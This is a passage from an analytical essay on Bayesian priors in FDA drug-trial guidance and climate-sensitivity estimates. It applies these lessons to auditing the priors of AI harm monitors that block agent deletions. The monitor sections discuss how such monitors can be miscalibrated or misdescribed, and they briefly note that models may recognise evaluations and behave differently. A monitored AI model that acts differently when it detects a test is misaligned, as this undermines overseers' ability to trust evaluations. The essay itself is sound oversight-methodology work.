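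Harrell says the disagreement is greatest when researchers check results repeatedly during a trial. Conventional rules require stronger evidence at each check, because every check is another chance for a drug to pass by luck. A posterior needs no such correction if the prior is right. In Harrell's simulations, described in Gelman's *Frank Harrell on why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), the conventional rules usually led to correct conclusions but stopped trials far too late.

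The weakness of this argument is that it depends on the prior being right. Harrell acknowledges this, saying that the error rate is acceptable by definition if the analyst and the reviewer share a prior, and uses simulations to study what happens when they don't. The conventional error rate is useful in a dispute because it doesn't assume either side's prior. The FDA calls it a poor measure of borrowing, partly because it assumes no effect while the prior assumes some effect. But the trial is meant to find out whether there is an effect. A rate of 59% is a good reason to ask for a discount, even if the regulator doesn't insist on 2.5%.

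European regulators haven't settled the question, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) lists as an open problem in its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026). It also asks which other error measures could replace the conventional one, and mentions tipping-point analysis as a way to judge how plausible a prior must be. The EMA plans to publish a draft position in September 2027 and a final one in June 2028. At a meeting in June 2025, an assessor from the Dutch medicines regulator raised the problem of how to test drugs equally strictly under different methods (van de Ven, in *Perspectives on Bayesian statistics in regulatory decision making*). A company that can choose between methods has a reason to pick the one under which its drug is more likely to pass.

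### Sceptics and enthusiasts

A sceptical prior assigns a low probability to large benefits, while an enthusiastic one starts from the belief that the drug works. The FDA suggests that a sceptical prior may suit a drug if closely related drugs have failed, or if it can offer only a small improvement on an existing treatment. Researchers can also use the two priors to decide when to stop a trial early. They stop for success only if the results would persuade a sceptic, and for failure only if the results would discourage an enthusiast.

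The FDA notes that sceptical priors haven't been standard practice in drug development. The drug company proposes the prior, so it has little reason to choose one that makes approval harder. Gelman and colleagues also worry that companies will hide optimistic assumptions in the prior. They propose that the company state its prior clearly and that readers be able to assess how much it affects the result. The FDA's requirements largely do this, but they don't require anyone outside the company to write the sceptical prior.

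How well this works depends on the reviewers. Evans, Fleming, Janes and Dodd published a more critical comment on the draft in the medical journal *JAMA*. Harrell read parts of it as implying that FDA reviewers don't understand priors very well. He replied that in eight years working at the agency, he had seen companies mislead reviewers in only a few areas, all involving traditional statistics, such as unchecked model assumptions. That experience makes him well informed but hardly neutral. Few past applications have given reviewers practice with priors.

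The EOLIA trial, published in 2018, shows how much the choice between a sceptical and an enthusiastic prior can matter. It tested treating severe lung failure with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. After 60 days, 35% of the patients assigned to the machine had died, compared with 46% of the others. With 249 patients, the difference was not statistically significant by the conventional standard, and many readers considered the trial a failure.

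Later that year, Goligher and colleagues reanalysed the results with several priors. A minimally informative prior gave a 96% probability that the machine reduces deaths. A sceptical prior, equivalent to data from 264 patients showing no benefit, gave 88%. An enthusiastic prior, equivalent to data from the same number of patients showing a 22% lower risk of death, gave 99%. The machine passes only with the enthusiastic prior if c is 97.5%, but it passes with all three if c is 85%, so the choice among them no longer affects the decision.

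Goligher and colleagues knew the trial's results before they chose their priors, so a critic could suspect them of picking any single prior to get the answer they wanted. Publishing results for the whole range of priors largely answers that suspicion. A doctor with a dying patient and an available machine might reasonably act on an 88% probability of benefit, while a health system deciding whether to buy a hundred machines might want a higher one. The conventional result, "not significant", gave neither of them a probability to use.

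Gelman and colleagues also point out that the FDA's decisions already involve informal judgment. They cite a survey of 912 applications in which the agency didn't consistently refer to its earlier reasoning. Officials approved some applications after reinterpreting old evidence rather than receiving new evidence. An explicit prior can be biased, but people can see it and argue with it.

### Which past data count

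The FDA asks companies to judge outside data by its quality, its age, and how closely the patients, treatments and measurements match those in the new trial. It prefers data on individual patients to published averages because it lets reviewers adjust for differences between the groups. It also considers it safer to borrow the comparison between groups from an earlier randomised trial than to borrow the control group alone. A difference between hospitals may shift the results of both groups in a trial by the same amount and leave the comparison unchanged, but that shift would remain in the results of a control group borrowed alone.

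Such criteria still leave room for disagreement. For two diabetes drugs, FDA reviewers accepted adult data in supporting analyses of trials in children. The disease progresses differently in children, but the reviewers judged the underlying biology similar enough. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked the FDA not to treat children as one group, since adult data may be relevant to a 15-year-old but much less relevant to a toddler. It also opposed a fixed limit on how old the data can be, arguing that the FDA should consider whether they still reflect current care.

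Duke-Margolis wants companies to be able to use patient records from outside the United States, especially for rare diseases. It acknowledges that these records contain measurement errors and miss some differences between patients, and that it is hard to decide how much to discount the records. BIO argued that the FDA shouldn't limit borrowing to cases where a full trial is impractical, because ignoring relevant evidence is also a mistake. That is a good argument for borrowing in principle, but when a full trial is possible, running it also tests whether the old data apply.

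These are disputes about reference classes. Regulators haven't found a formula that settles them, but they can make the company define its reference class before it knows which choice will help. A list of rejected studies also helps, because a reviewer can ask what the prior would have been with them included.

### When the data overwhelm the prior

Pfizer and BioNTech also used a Bayesian analysis in the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine, but hardly anyone argued about the prior. The protocol fixed it in advance as Beta(0.700102, 1), for the share of Covid cases that would occur in the vaccinated group. Its average is 41%, the share expected if the vaccine prevents 30% of cases and the two groups are the same size. To succeed at the final analysis, the vaccine needed a 98.6% probability of preventing more than 30% of cases. The companies chose their thresholds to keep the overall false-positive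 rate at 2.5%.

The prior's effective sample size was 1.7 cases. The final analysis included 170 cases, only 8 of them in the vaccinated group, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. A uniform prior would change the estimate by about 0.2 percentage points. Even a prior worth 170 cases, centred on the same 30%, would have given an estimate of about 70% and easily met the criterion.

The trial had more than 43,000 participants, but the prior lost its influence because 170 of them fell ill. A monitor's log of 43,000 harmless deletions contains no cases of harm, so the prior still determines the estimated risk. The number of harmful actions therefore matters more than the total number of logged actions, and a developer who reports only the total can make the prior seem unimportant.

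### What carries over to AI monitors

A monitor's developer could follow most of the FDA's documentation rules with few changes. It could record the prior before testing begins, list the logs it used and those it rejected, and show how many commands the monitor would block under other priors. When it replaces the model behind an agent, it could also use the old model's log to inform the prior for the new one, as drug companies do with data from earlier patients.

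Suppose the old model made 100,000 deletions, of which 100 did harm, and the new one has made 10,000, of which 30 did harm. Counting both logs in full gives a harm rate of 1 in 846, while counting only the new one gives 1 in 333. A power prior that counts each old deletion as a tenth of a new one gives 1 in 500. The developer would have to justify that fraction, ideally before the new model's results are known, because a larger fraction gives a lower estimate of harm.

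Effective sample size is a less reliable guide for monitors. After a long clean record, Beta(0.1, 99.9) gives a far lower estimate of harm than Beta(1, 999), even though its effective sample size is only 100 actions, compared with 1,000. An auditor relying on effective sample size would worry more about Beta(1, 999).

Robust mixtures also need care when harm is rare. Suppose a developer puts 80% of the weight on an optimistic prior, Beta(1, 9999), with a mean of 1 in 10,000, and 20% on the uniform prior. The agent then does harm 10 times in 10,000 actions, ten times the expected rate. The optimistic prior's weight should fall, but it rises to 95%, because the uniform prior spreads its probability over rates as high as 50% or 90% and so gives this record an even lower probability. If the developer replaces the uniform prior with Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1 in 100, the weight on the optimistic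 prior falls to 18%. A mixture protects against an optimistic prior only if the alternative puts enough of its probability near realistic rates of harm.

Other features of drug trials have no good equivalent in AI harm monitoring. A trial has a defined endpoint, such as death within 60 days or a positive test with symptoms, and the company can't change it after seeing the results without everyone noticing. A monitor's developer decides what counts as harm and may revise the definition as new kinds of damage appear. A trial also has a planned number of patients or cases, so a regulator can compare the prior with the amount of data expected and knows when to judge the result. Because a monitor keeps running, its developer could announce success after any convenient period without harm.

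Drug trials randomly assign patients to treatments and follow both groups, so researchers learn what happens without the drug. When a monitor blocks an AI agent from deleting something, nobody normally finds out whether the deletion would have done harm. A drug also stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, while a developer may replace an agent's model several times a year. After each replacement, someone has to decide which past data still count, often before the previous model has done enough harm to measure.

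## Priors in climate policy

A regulator can reject the prior a drug company proposes for a trial, but no regulator reviews the priors climate researchers use. For decades, separate groups have used their own priors and overlapping evidence to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Governments have built the results into policy. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024) recounts that a US panel put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C in 1979, and that the IPCC still gave that range in 2013. The top of the range means three times as much eventual warming as the bottom.

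### Uniform on one scale, lopsided on the other

Doubling the carbon dioxide traps roughly 3.7 extra watts of heat per square metre. The planet then warms until it sheds that much extra heat to space. The feedback parameter, λ, measures how much extra heat it sheds for each degree of warming, which depends heavily on how clouds respond. If F is the trapped heat, the climate sensitivity S is

**S = F / λ**

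A λ of 1.2 gives a sensitivity of about 3°C, and halving λ to 0.6 doubles that to about 6°C.

A researcher who claims to know nothing could give every value of λ the same probability, or every value of S, but not both. As λ rises from 0.4 to 0.8, S falls from about 9°C to 5°C. As λ rises from 2.4 to 2.8, S falls only from 1.5°C to 1.3°C. A uniform prior on λ gives both steps the same probability, so it spreads that probability thinly over high sensitivities and packs it tightly over low ones. To convert a density on λ into a density on S, we multiply it by the rate at which λ changes with S, which is F/S². This gives

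**uniform on λ: density of S ∝ 1/S²**

and, by the same argument in reverse,

**uniform on S: density of λ ∝ 1/λ²**

*Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) shows how much the choice of prior matters by combining three priors with the same record of warming since the nineteenth century. Two are uniform from 0.37 to 10, one on S and the other on λ. The third, a half-Cauchy prior, declines slowly from its peak at zero and puts half its probability above 5°C.

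| Prior | Chance of S below 1.5°C before the data | Chance of S above 4.5°C before the data | Median after the data | 5–95% range after the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on S | 12% | 57% | 2.1°C | 1.2–6.3°C |
| Uniform on λ | 78% | 5% | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.1°C |
| Half-Cauchy on S | 19% | 53% | 2.0°C | 1.1–5.0°C |

The lower limits nearly agree, but the upper limits differ by as much as 3°C. The warming record can't easily distinguish a λ of 0.4 from one of 0.6 because the difference in heat is small, yet the first implies a sensitivity of 9°C and the second 6°C. The uniform prior on S also needs a cap, and nobody has a good argument for where to set it. If the data can't rule out a λ of zero, the upper limit rises without bound as the cap rises.

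The designer of a harm monitor can make the same mistake. A uniform prior on the harm rate makes a monitor block almost everything. A uniform prior from 1 to a million on the average number of actions per harmful one, which is 1 divided by the harm rate, instead gives an average harm rate of about 1 in 72,000. If allowing a harmful action is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the monitor then needs a likelihood ratio of about 720 to block an action.

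A researcher can also use a prior without noticing. Annan and Hargreaves describe someone who drops a stone from head height while a colleague times the fall with a stopwatch. The watch reads 0.60 seconds, with a typical error of 0.25 seconds. If the colleague treats this as a bell curve for the true time, they will conclude that there is a 16% chance that the person dropping the stone is under 60 cm tall. The colleague has confused the probability of the reading given the true time with the probability of the true time given the reading, which amounts to assuming a uniform prior on the time. With a prior based on the heights of British men, the estimated height stays at 1.75 metres, because the stopwatch reading adds almost no information. Annan and Hargreaves found hidden priors of this kind in several published estimates of climate sensitivity, including one of their own. They hadn't chosen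 that prior deliberately, and they think few researchers would.

### The uniform prior in the IPCC's 2007 assessment

The dispute over these priors began in earnest at an IPCC workshop in July 2004. According to *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (Lewis, 2014), David Frame and Myles Allen of Oxford argued at the workshop that researchers could recast any study of climate sensitivity in Bayesian terms. The paper that followed, *Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005), showed that every probabilistic estimate of sensitivity depends critically on the investigators' prior.

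Frame and colleagues proposed choosing the prior according to the purpose of the forecast. Researchers should use a uniform prior on S to estimate S, and a uniform prior on a measure of shorter-term warming to forecast warming this century. With the prior for this century's warming, Frame and colleagues gave a range for S of 1.4 to 4.1°C. With a uniform prior on S, the upper 95% limit was 11.6°C, which Frame, Booth and colleagues raised to 14.5°C in a 2014 correction after Lewis found a mistake in how they had calculated the likelihoods.

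The idea behind the remedy is sensible, because a very high sensitivity takes centuries to show its full effect, so whether S is 6°C or 10°C matters less to a forecast for 2100. That justifies giving the difference less weight in the decision, but it doesn't change the probability that S exceeds 6°C, because the planet has one sensitivity whatever the forecast is for. The prior should not change with the question, just as a harm monitor's prior should not rise because a server turns out to hold hospital records.

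In the blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006), Annan praised the paper for showing that equally natural descriptions of ignorance can lead to very different conclusions, but objected that a uniform prior on S expresses a strong belief in high sensitivity. By his account in *ipcc ar4 comments* (2007), Allen and Frame dismissed this objection as "just a rhetorical flourish". The arithmetic supports Annan, since a uniform prior from 0 to 20°C puts a 70% chance on values above 6°C before any observations are considered.

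In its fourth assessment, the IPCC (2007) used uniform priors on the quantity being estimated unless it stated otherwise. It acknowledged that such priors generally give more weight to high climate sensitivities than priors based on expert judgment do, and that the choice of prior affected the results because the data only weakly constrained the upper limit. It defended its choice by arguing that a common prior lets readers compare what different datasets contribute.

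To make that comparison, the IPCC converted the results of seven studies to a uniform prior on S. One of them, by Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory, had used a uniform prior on λ. When Annan and Hargreaves reran that study's data with both priors, the upper 95% limit was 3.2°C with the original prior and 6.9°C with the IPCC's. A common prior is a reasonable tool for comparing datasets, but the converted curves appeared to show what the evidence implied about the planet, and policymakers had no easy way to see how much the choice of prior had affected them.

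Annan and Hargreaves made their full case against the uniform prior in 2011. Many recent studies had put the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C at more than 5%. According to their abstract, quoted in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), more reasonable priors lowered the upper 95% limit to about 4°C. They added that this change strongly affected projections of economic losses. The IPCC's overall judgment in 2007 was less extreme than many of the converted curves. The IPCC put the probability of a sensitivity between 2 and 4.5°C above 66%, but left open how likely higher values were.

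### Separating the prior from the data

In 2020, Sherwood and 24 colleagues tried to reduce the prior's influence by combining three kinds of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since about 1850, and the climates of the distant past. Their baseline prior was uniform on λ, and they also tried one that was uniform on S. The baseline gave S a median of 3.1°C and a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, about half as wide as the IPCC's 2013 range. The IPCC adopted roughly this range in 2021.

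Sherwood and Forest report that switching between the two priors still moved the limits of the range as much as leaving out an entire line of evidence. They add that agreeing on a prior could therefore substantially reduce the apparent uncertainty. That is true, but agreement among researchers would add no information about the planet.

Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, reanalysed the assessment in 2022 with a Jeffreys prior, corrected likelihoods and many revised inputs. The median fell to 2.16°C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7°C. Sherwood and Forest replied that Lewis had found differences of opinion rather than errors, and had used evidence selectively. They attributed the lower and narrower range mainly to two revisions, which weakened the estimated cooling effect of air pollution and reduced the "pattern effect", an adjustment for the difference between the geographical pattern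 of ocean warming so far and the long-run pattern that models project.

Lewis submitted a response, *Comment on "Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (2025), to the same journal, which reviewed it in public. In that review, Sherwood suggested that the narrowing instead came from a prior that few scientists would accept. Sherwood also asked for a breakdown of each change's effect, which the published version includes.

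| Changes made, cumulatively | 5% limit | Median | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the 2020 baseline | 2.3°C | 3.1°C | 4.7°C |
| Corrected likelihoods and a Jeffreys prior | 2.3°C | 3.23°C | 5.05°C |
| Revised effect of doubling carbon dioxide, and related conversions | 1.95°C | 2.82°C | 4.35°C |
| Newer data on recent warming and past climates | 1.65°C | 2.36°C | 3.65°C |
| Revised clouds, air pollution, pattern effect and one minor feedback | 1.55°C | 2.16°C | 3.2°C |

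The new prior and the corrected likelihoods together raised the median by 0.13°C, contributing about equally, and the revised inputs then lowered it by 1.07°C. With the likelihoods already corrected, changing only the prior widened the 5–95% range slightly, from 2.25–4.85°C to 2.3–5.05°C, the opposite of what Sherwood had suggested. The revisions to air pollution and the pattern effect also made little difference, and Sherwood had conceded during the review that the 2024 article might have been wrong about them.

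The final range is narrower largely because it is lower. The width of the 5–95% range is 76% of the median in Lewis's analysis and 77% in the 2020 baseline. When S is inversely proportional to λ, a larger λ with the same relative uncertainty gives a smaller range in degrees.

Lewis and Sherwood disagree about the physics behind the revised effect of doubling carbon dioxide (F), which with related conversions lowered the median by 0.41°C, and no choice of prior can settle that disagreement. In computer simulations that suddenly quadruple carbon dioxide, researchers fit a straight line to the planet's heat imbalance as it warms. The line's slope gives λ, and its starting point gives an estimate of F. Feedbacks usually weaken during the simulation, so this estimate of F is too low. Lewis, who calls the revision undoubtedly appropriate, argues that anyone who takes λ from such a line must also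 take F from it, and so scales F down by about 14%. Sherwood answers that the 2020 team inferred both quantities from the long-run response, so scaling only one of them introduces an inconsistency. As a check, Sherwood points out that the team's evidence from feedback physics gave about 3.1°C, close to the typical climate model.

The prior had little effect here partly because Lewis's Jeffreys prior was similar to the uniform prior on λ for some of the evidence, and partly because combining three lines of evidence reduced the prior's influence. The prior mattered far more with the historical record alone. A uniform prior on S from 0 to 20°C gave a median of 8.5°C and an upper limit of 18.6°C, close to the 20°C cap. Lewis's prior gave a median of 4.2°C from the same inputs, even with corrected likelihoods that favoured higher values.

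Lewis holds that a 90% range should contain the truth about 90% of the time in repeated use, which is what Jeffreys priors aim for. Lewis also warns that experts form their expectations from the same observations that later enter the likelihood, so using an expert's prior can count those observations twice. This warning also applies to a monitor whose engineers have already read the logs. Sherwood and Forest reply that a probability is most useful to decision-makers when it represents what someone really expects and would bet a lot of money on. Annan and Hargreaves raise an objection that is serious for a system guarding against rare disasters. They argue that a Jeffreys prior gives no weight to possibilities that the observations can't detect, and that failing to observe something is no reason to rule it out.

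Other researchers think the 2020 estimate is too low. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, are more than 99% confident that sensitivity is substantially above 3°C, largely because they think air pollution has hidden more warming than the IPCC estimates. In Lewis's analysis, the chance that sensitivity is above 3°C is between 5% and 17%. They disagree mostly about how to read the evidence, so sharing a prior would not resolve the disagreement.

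### Combining many experts' priors

Two members of the 2020 team later proposed a way to organise the next assessment. In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, Marvel and Webb (2025) identify three subjective choices researchers can't avoid: which evidence to use, which model connects it to sensitivity, and which prior to start from.

The 2020 assessment estimated that the planet was 5°C colder during the last ice age, and another study published that year estimated 6.1°C, with much less uncertainty. The two studies agreed on the main causes of the cooling but differed on how strong those causes were. With the same simple model and the same prior, the first set of estimates gives a climate sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.7°C, and the second gives 2.6 to 4.7°C. Someone who audited only the prior would miss this difference.

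The prior can also enter while researchers are still collecting the evidence. Marvel and Webb pooled published estimates of ice-age cooling in two ways. The 90% range was 4.8 to 5.9°C when they allowed for real differences between studies, but assuming instead that every study measured exactly the same thing narrowed it to 4.5 to 4.8°C.

Marvel and Webb describe a related difficulty, the Twin Peaks problem, which arises when two lines of evidence point to different values. Multiplying their likelihoods leaves only the small region where they overlap, so the answer can look more certain the more they conflict. Marvel and Webb suggest testing a second model in which the two lines measure slightly different things. For example, feedbacks may have been stronger in a cold climate than they will be in a warm one. The data favour this model by 1.33 to 1 with the 2020 team's evidence, but slightly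 favour the simpler model with the other ice-age estimates. Neither result is strong, so the choice between the models depends mostly on their prior odds.

Under their scheme, the organisers choose the model and the rules for pooling studies, and individual experts state priors on the model's parameters. Each expert starts with the same weight. The data then update every expert's prior, and also the weights:

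**new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the expert's prior gave to the data**

Suppose the evidence points to a λ of 1.3, with a standard error of 0.44. One expert has a broad prior centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A second is almost certain that λ is 3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, which implies a climate sensitivity near 1.3°C. The evidence barely changes the second expert's opinion, but it cuts that expert's weight from 50% to about 0.1%. Marvel and Webb recommend the scheme partly because it handles such stubborn experts without anyone having to exclude them.

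However, the formula penalises experts for predicting badly, not for being too certain. If the second expert had been equally certain that λ was 1.3, the weight would have risen to about 62%. This is a serious weakness for a harm monitor that has seen no harm. After 10,000 harmless deletions, an expert with a Beta(0.1, 99.9) prior would have 87% of the weight and one with a Beta(1, 999) prior would have 13%. An expert who was certain that deletions never do harm would outweigh the Beta(1, 999) expert by 11 to 1. The scheme would let the most complacent member of the panel set the monitor's prior, and only a harmful deletion could change that.

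### Climate sensitivity in US policy

Governments usually feed a climate sensitivity distribution into economic models, where the climate scientists' posterior becomes a prior. In 2010, a US interagency working group did this to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Agencies count that amount as a benefit for each ton a regulation cuts.

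The group considered four shapes for the distribution of S. It fitted each to the IPCC's 2007 judgment, with a median of 3°C and a two-thirds chance of a value between 2 and 4.5°C, and cut each off at 10°C. These constraints did not determine the shape of the upper tail below the cutoff.

| Shape | 95% limit | Chance of S above 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 5.2°C | 1% |
| Gamma | 5.6°C | 3% |
| Log-normal | 6.0°C | 5% |
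| Roe–Baker | 7.1°C | 9% |

The group chose Roe–Baker, named after two scientists who had started from a bell curve on the strength of the feedbacks. Because S is inversely proportional to λ, a bell curve on the feedbacks gives a curve on S with a long upper tail. The group said Roe–Baker was the only candidate based on climate theory, and that its upper limit was closest to those of earlier studies. The first reason is respectable, although the theory doesn't show that uncertainty about feedbacks has to follow a bell curve. The second is weaker, since many of those studies had used the uniform prior on S that Annan and Hargreaves were criticising.

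The choice could easily have changed the result. If damage grows with the square of the eventual warming, the expected damage is nearly 40% higher under Roe–Baker than under the Weibull shape, although both match everything the group took from the IPCC. The group published a central estimate of $21 a ton, and also a figure of $65, from the 95th percentile of its simulations, to represent worse-than-expected outcomes. It listed the alternative shapes and gave reasons for its choice, so critics could rerun the calculation with another shape.

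Fifteen years later, the argument about priors itself appeared in a government document. In July 2025, the US Energy Department published a review of climate science by five researchers it had selected. They faulted the 2020 assessment for "methodological errors, outdated input values, and use of subjective Bayesian priors", as quoted in *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025). These complaints closely follow Lewis's.

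Lewis's table shows that correcting the likelihoods and replacing the subjective prior both raised the estimate, and only the revised inputs lowered it. Anyone who rejected the 2020 assessment purely because of its prior should therefore have ended up with a slightly higher estimate of climate sensitivity.

The Environmental Protection Agency cited the review that summer when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. It completed the repeal in February 2026, relying mainly on a legal argument about its powers under the Clean Air Act, so it didn't have to decide whose estimate of climate sensitivity was right.

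## Auditing a monitor's prior

Lewis and Sherwood could argue about their priors because both had published them. Most harm monitors have no written prior, and a developer that writes one down may still ship a monitor whose decisions reflect a different one. An auditor therefore has to infer the prior from the monitor's behaviour, then compare it with any prior the developer has declared.

### Finding where the monitor switches

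The auditor first asks for the prior, the logs or expert judgments behind it, the definition of harm, and the cost ratio or blocking threshold. The auditor needs the cost ratio because they can't separate its effect from the prior's by looking only at the monitor's decisions. The developer should hand these over before any testing, so that it can't choose the figures to fit the results.

Such a request might produce very little now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify, and worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science. But Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI. The risk of losing files is much easier to measure, and a developer could declare a prior for deletions today.

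Next, the auditor writes a series of test cases that repeat the same deletion command with increasingly strong evidence of harm, and calculates the likelihood ratio for each from past cases. For example, outside links appear in 40% of harmful deletions and 2% of harmless ones, which gives a ratio of 20. A language-model monitor may answer differently when the wording changes, so each test case needs many versions of the command. Suppose the declared cost ratio is 1/100 and the results are as follows.

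| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Blocked, out of 50 versions | Prior odds that would put this rung exactly on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 to 300 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 30 | 46 | 1 to 3,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 to 10,000 |

The monitor switches from allowing to blocking somewhere between ratios of 10 and 30. Rearranging the guardrail's blocking rule gives

**implied prior odds = cost ratio ÷ likelihood ratio at the switch**

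which puts the implied prior between about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 1,000. Extra rungs at 15 and 20 would narrow the range.

If the developer had declared a prior of 1 in 10,000, the monitor should have switched to blocking at a ratio of 100, but it switched at a ratio three to ten times lower. The monitor may be starting from a higher prior, treating harm as worse than the developer declared, or treating the evidence as stronger than the auditor does. The audit has shown that the declared figures don't describe the monitor, but not which of them is wrong.

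The auditor's own likelihood ratios are also uncertain. If the log contains only ten harmful deletions and four of them involved outside links, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 69%, which puts the likelihood ratio between about 8 and 34. That fourfold uncertainty carries over to the implied prior. Having few recorded harms therefore makes the prior harder to audit as well.

The monitor might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Auditors can reduce the problem by building test cases from real commands instead of inventing them.

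### Recovering a prior from published conclusions

An auditor without access to the monitor can sometimes work from documents. If a developer publishes its data and its conclusion, the auditor can solve Bayes' rule for the prior that connects them. In *The perception of climate sensitivity*, a Tinbergen Institute discussion paper, Ikefuji and Magnus (2020) tried this on the IPCC, which they compare to a committee that meets in private, reads public data and issues a public conclusion.

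The calculation is simple when everything follows a bell curve. Precision is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation, and when someone combines a prior with data, the precisions add. Subtracting gives

**prior precision = posterior precision − data precision**

**prior mean = (posterior mean × posterior precision − data mean × data precision) ÷ prior precision**

Climate sensitivity has a long upper tail, so Ikefuji and Magnus applied these formulas to its logarithm. They fitted the posterior curve to the IPCC's 2013 statements and got a median of 2.9°C and a standard deviation of 0.53 on the log scale. Their data came from 15 studies that the IPCC had considered.

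They ran into trouble at once. A conclusion that combines a prior with data should be more precise than the data alone, but every one of the 15 studies claimed more precision than the IPCC did. With any of them as the data, the first formula gives a negative precision, and no prior fits. Ikefuji and Magnus argue, reasonably, that the studies' error ranges leave out the differences between studies, which used different methods and periods. They therefore assumed a wider spread for the data and tried three values, all above 0.53 because the formula needs them to be. They combined these with four possible averages, making twelve scenarios. With their preferred average, the results are:

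| Assumed spread of the data (log scale) | Median of the implied prior | Upper 95% limit of the implied prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.7°C | 24°C |
| 0.7 (preferred) | 3.2°C | 12.2°C |
| 0.8 | 3.1°C | 9.9°C |

Ikefuji and Magnus conclude that IPCC scientists started from a climate sensitivity between 3 and 4°C and considered a disaster much more likely than the IPCC's 2007 report indicated. They put the probability of a sensitivity above 6°C at 4.2% in the 2007 report and at least 14.8% under the revealed prior.

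That is more than the method can support. Half of the twelve scenarios give a median outside 3 to 4°C, and the whole set runs from 2.6 to 7.6°C. The upper tail depends mostly on a spread the researchers had to assume. A simpler explanation for the IPCC's wide range is that its authors distrusted the studies and discounted them. Discounting the evidence and starting from a vague, worried prior can lead to the same published conclusion, just as they can lead a monitor to the same decision. Ikefuji and Magnus acknowledge that the IPCC may not reason in a Bayesian way at all, but reply that everybody has priors, whether or not they state them.

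The same approach is easier to apply to a harm monitor, because counts of harmful actions need less interpretation than climate studies. Suppose a developer reports 10,000 deletions without harm and puts the risk of the next one at 1 in 50,000. The prior's average must have been about 1 in 4,500 if the prior counts as 1,000 imaginary actions, or about 1 in 500 if it counts as 100. The auditor can't tell which is right from the published risk alone, so they should also ask for the upper limit the developer places on the harm rate.

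### Implicit priors in language models

When the monitor is a language model, the auditor can ask it how often deletions do harm. But a model may state one prior and use another. *AutoElicit* checks for this by asking a model for predictions on many inputs, fitting a simple formula to those predictions, and comparing the formula's coefficients with the priors the model gives when asked directly. An auditor could similarly compare a monitor's stated harm rate with the switch point on the ladder.

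Psychologists use a more indirect method, called iterated learning, to infer people's priors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted it to OpenAI's GPT-4. In one experiment, they told the model a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again, for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. Each new question depends only on the previous answer, so the influence of the starting age fades. If the model answers by sampling from its posterior, the distribution of its answers eventually matches its prior.

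The lifespan chains settled after about two rounds, and the most common answers matched those from earlier experiments with people. GPT-4 did better than people on the reigns of the pharaohs, which people overestimate because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether a recovered prior could predict fresh answers, asking GPT-4 whether a protein switches a gene on or off. For proteins that switch genes on, the recovered prior's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior's. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller typical error. These results are fairly weak evidence that the method had found the prior GPT-4 was using.

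The method also assumes that the model samples from a posterior, as Zhu and Griffiths point out. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines that assumption using another of their experiments. GPT-4 saw ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of heads, and the next ten flips were generated from that estimate. After 12 rounds, most estimates were close to 0 or 1, which looks like a prior that favors very biased coins. The paper separates models that sample their answers from models that give nearly the same answer every time, and warns that the second kind can produce a false prior.

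Suppose a model has no opinion about coins and always repeats the share of heads it has just seen. Sooner or later it sees ten heads or ten tails by luck, answers 1 or 0, and stays there. A short calculation shows that about two-thirds of its chains would be stuck at 0 or 1 after 12 rounds. With a harm monitor, the chain would settle at zero because samples of ten deletions almost never include a harmful one, and the monitor's prior estimate of harm would look far lower than it is. An auditor who uses the method should first repeat each question many times to see whether the answers vary as samples from a posterior would.

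The auditor can also change the base rate given to the monitor. The auditor tells it that 1 in 100 deletions in this environment does harm, finds the switch point, then repeats the test with a rate of 1 in 10,000. The evidence needed to block should rise about a hundredfold. If it only triples, the monitor is still relying mostly on its own prior. If it rises a hundredfold and both switch points fit the declared cost ratio, any discrepancy in the original audit probably came from the prior.

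Language models may not pass this test. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues asked several models to simulate biased coins and found that example flips influenced them more than a bias stated in the instructions. Once the models had seen enough flips, they updated in a broadly Bayesian way, and their remaining errors came mainly from poor priors. A developer who writes "harmful deletions are rare here" into a monitor's instructions may therefore change its prior less than intended.

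All these methods assume that the monitor has a single prior. The auditor can check this by testing whether the monitor's probabilities are coherent. Suppose a monitor puts the risk of a deletion at 1%, but at 5% if the folder contains outside links and 2% if it doesn't. No prior can produce those answers, because the overall risk has to lie between 2% and 5%. For a monitor like this, the auditor should report the range of implied priors across different wordings, since a single figure would depend on the wording used.

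### What blocked actions hide

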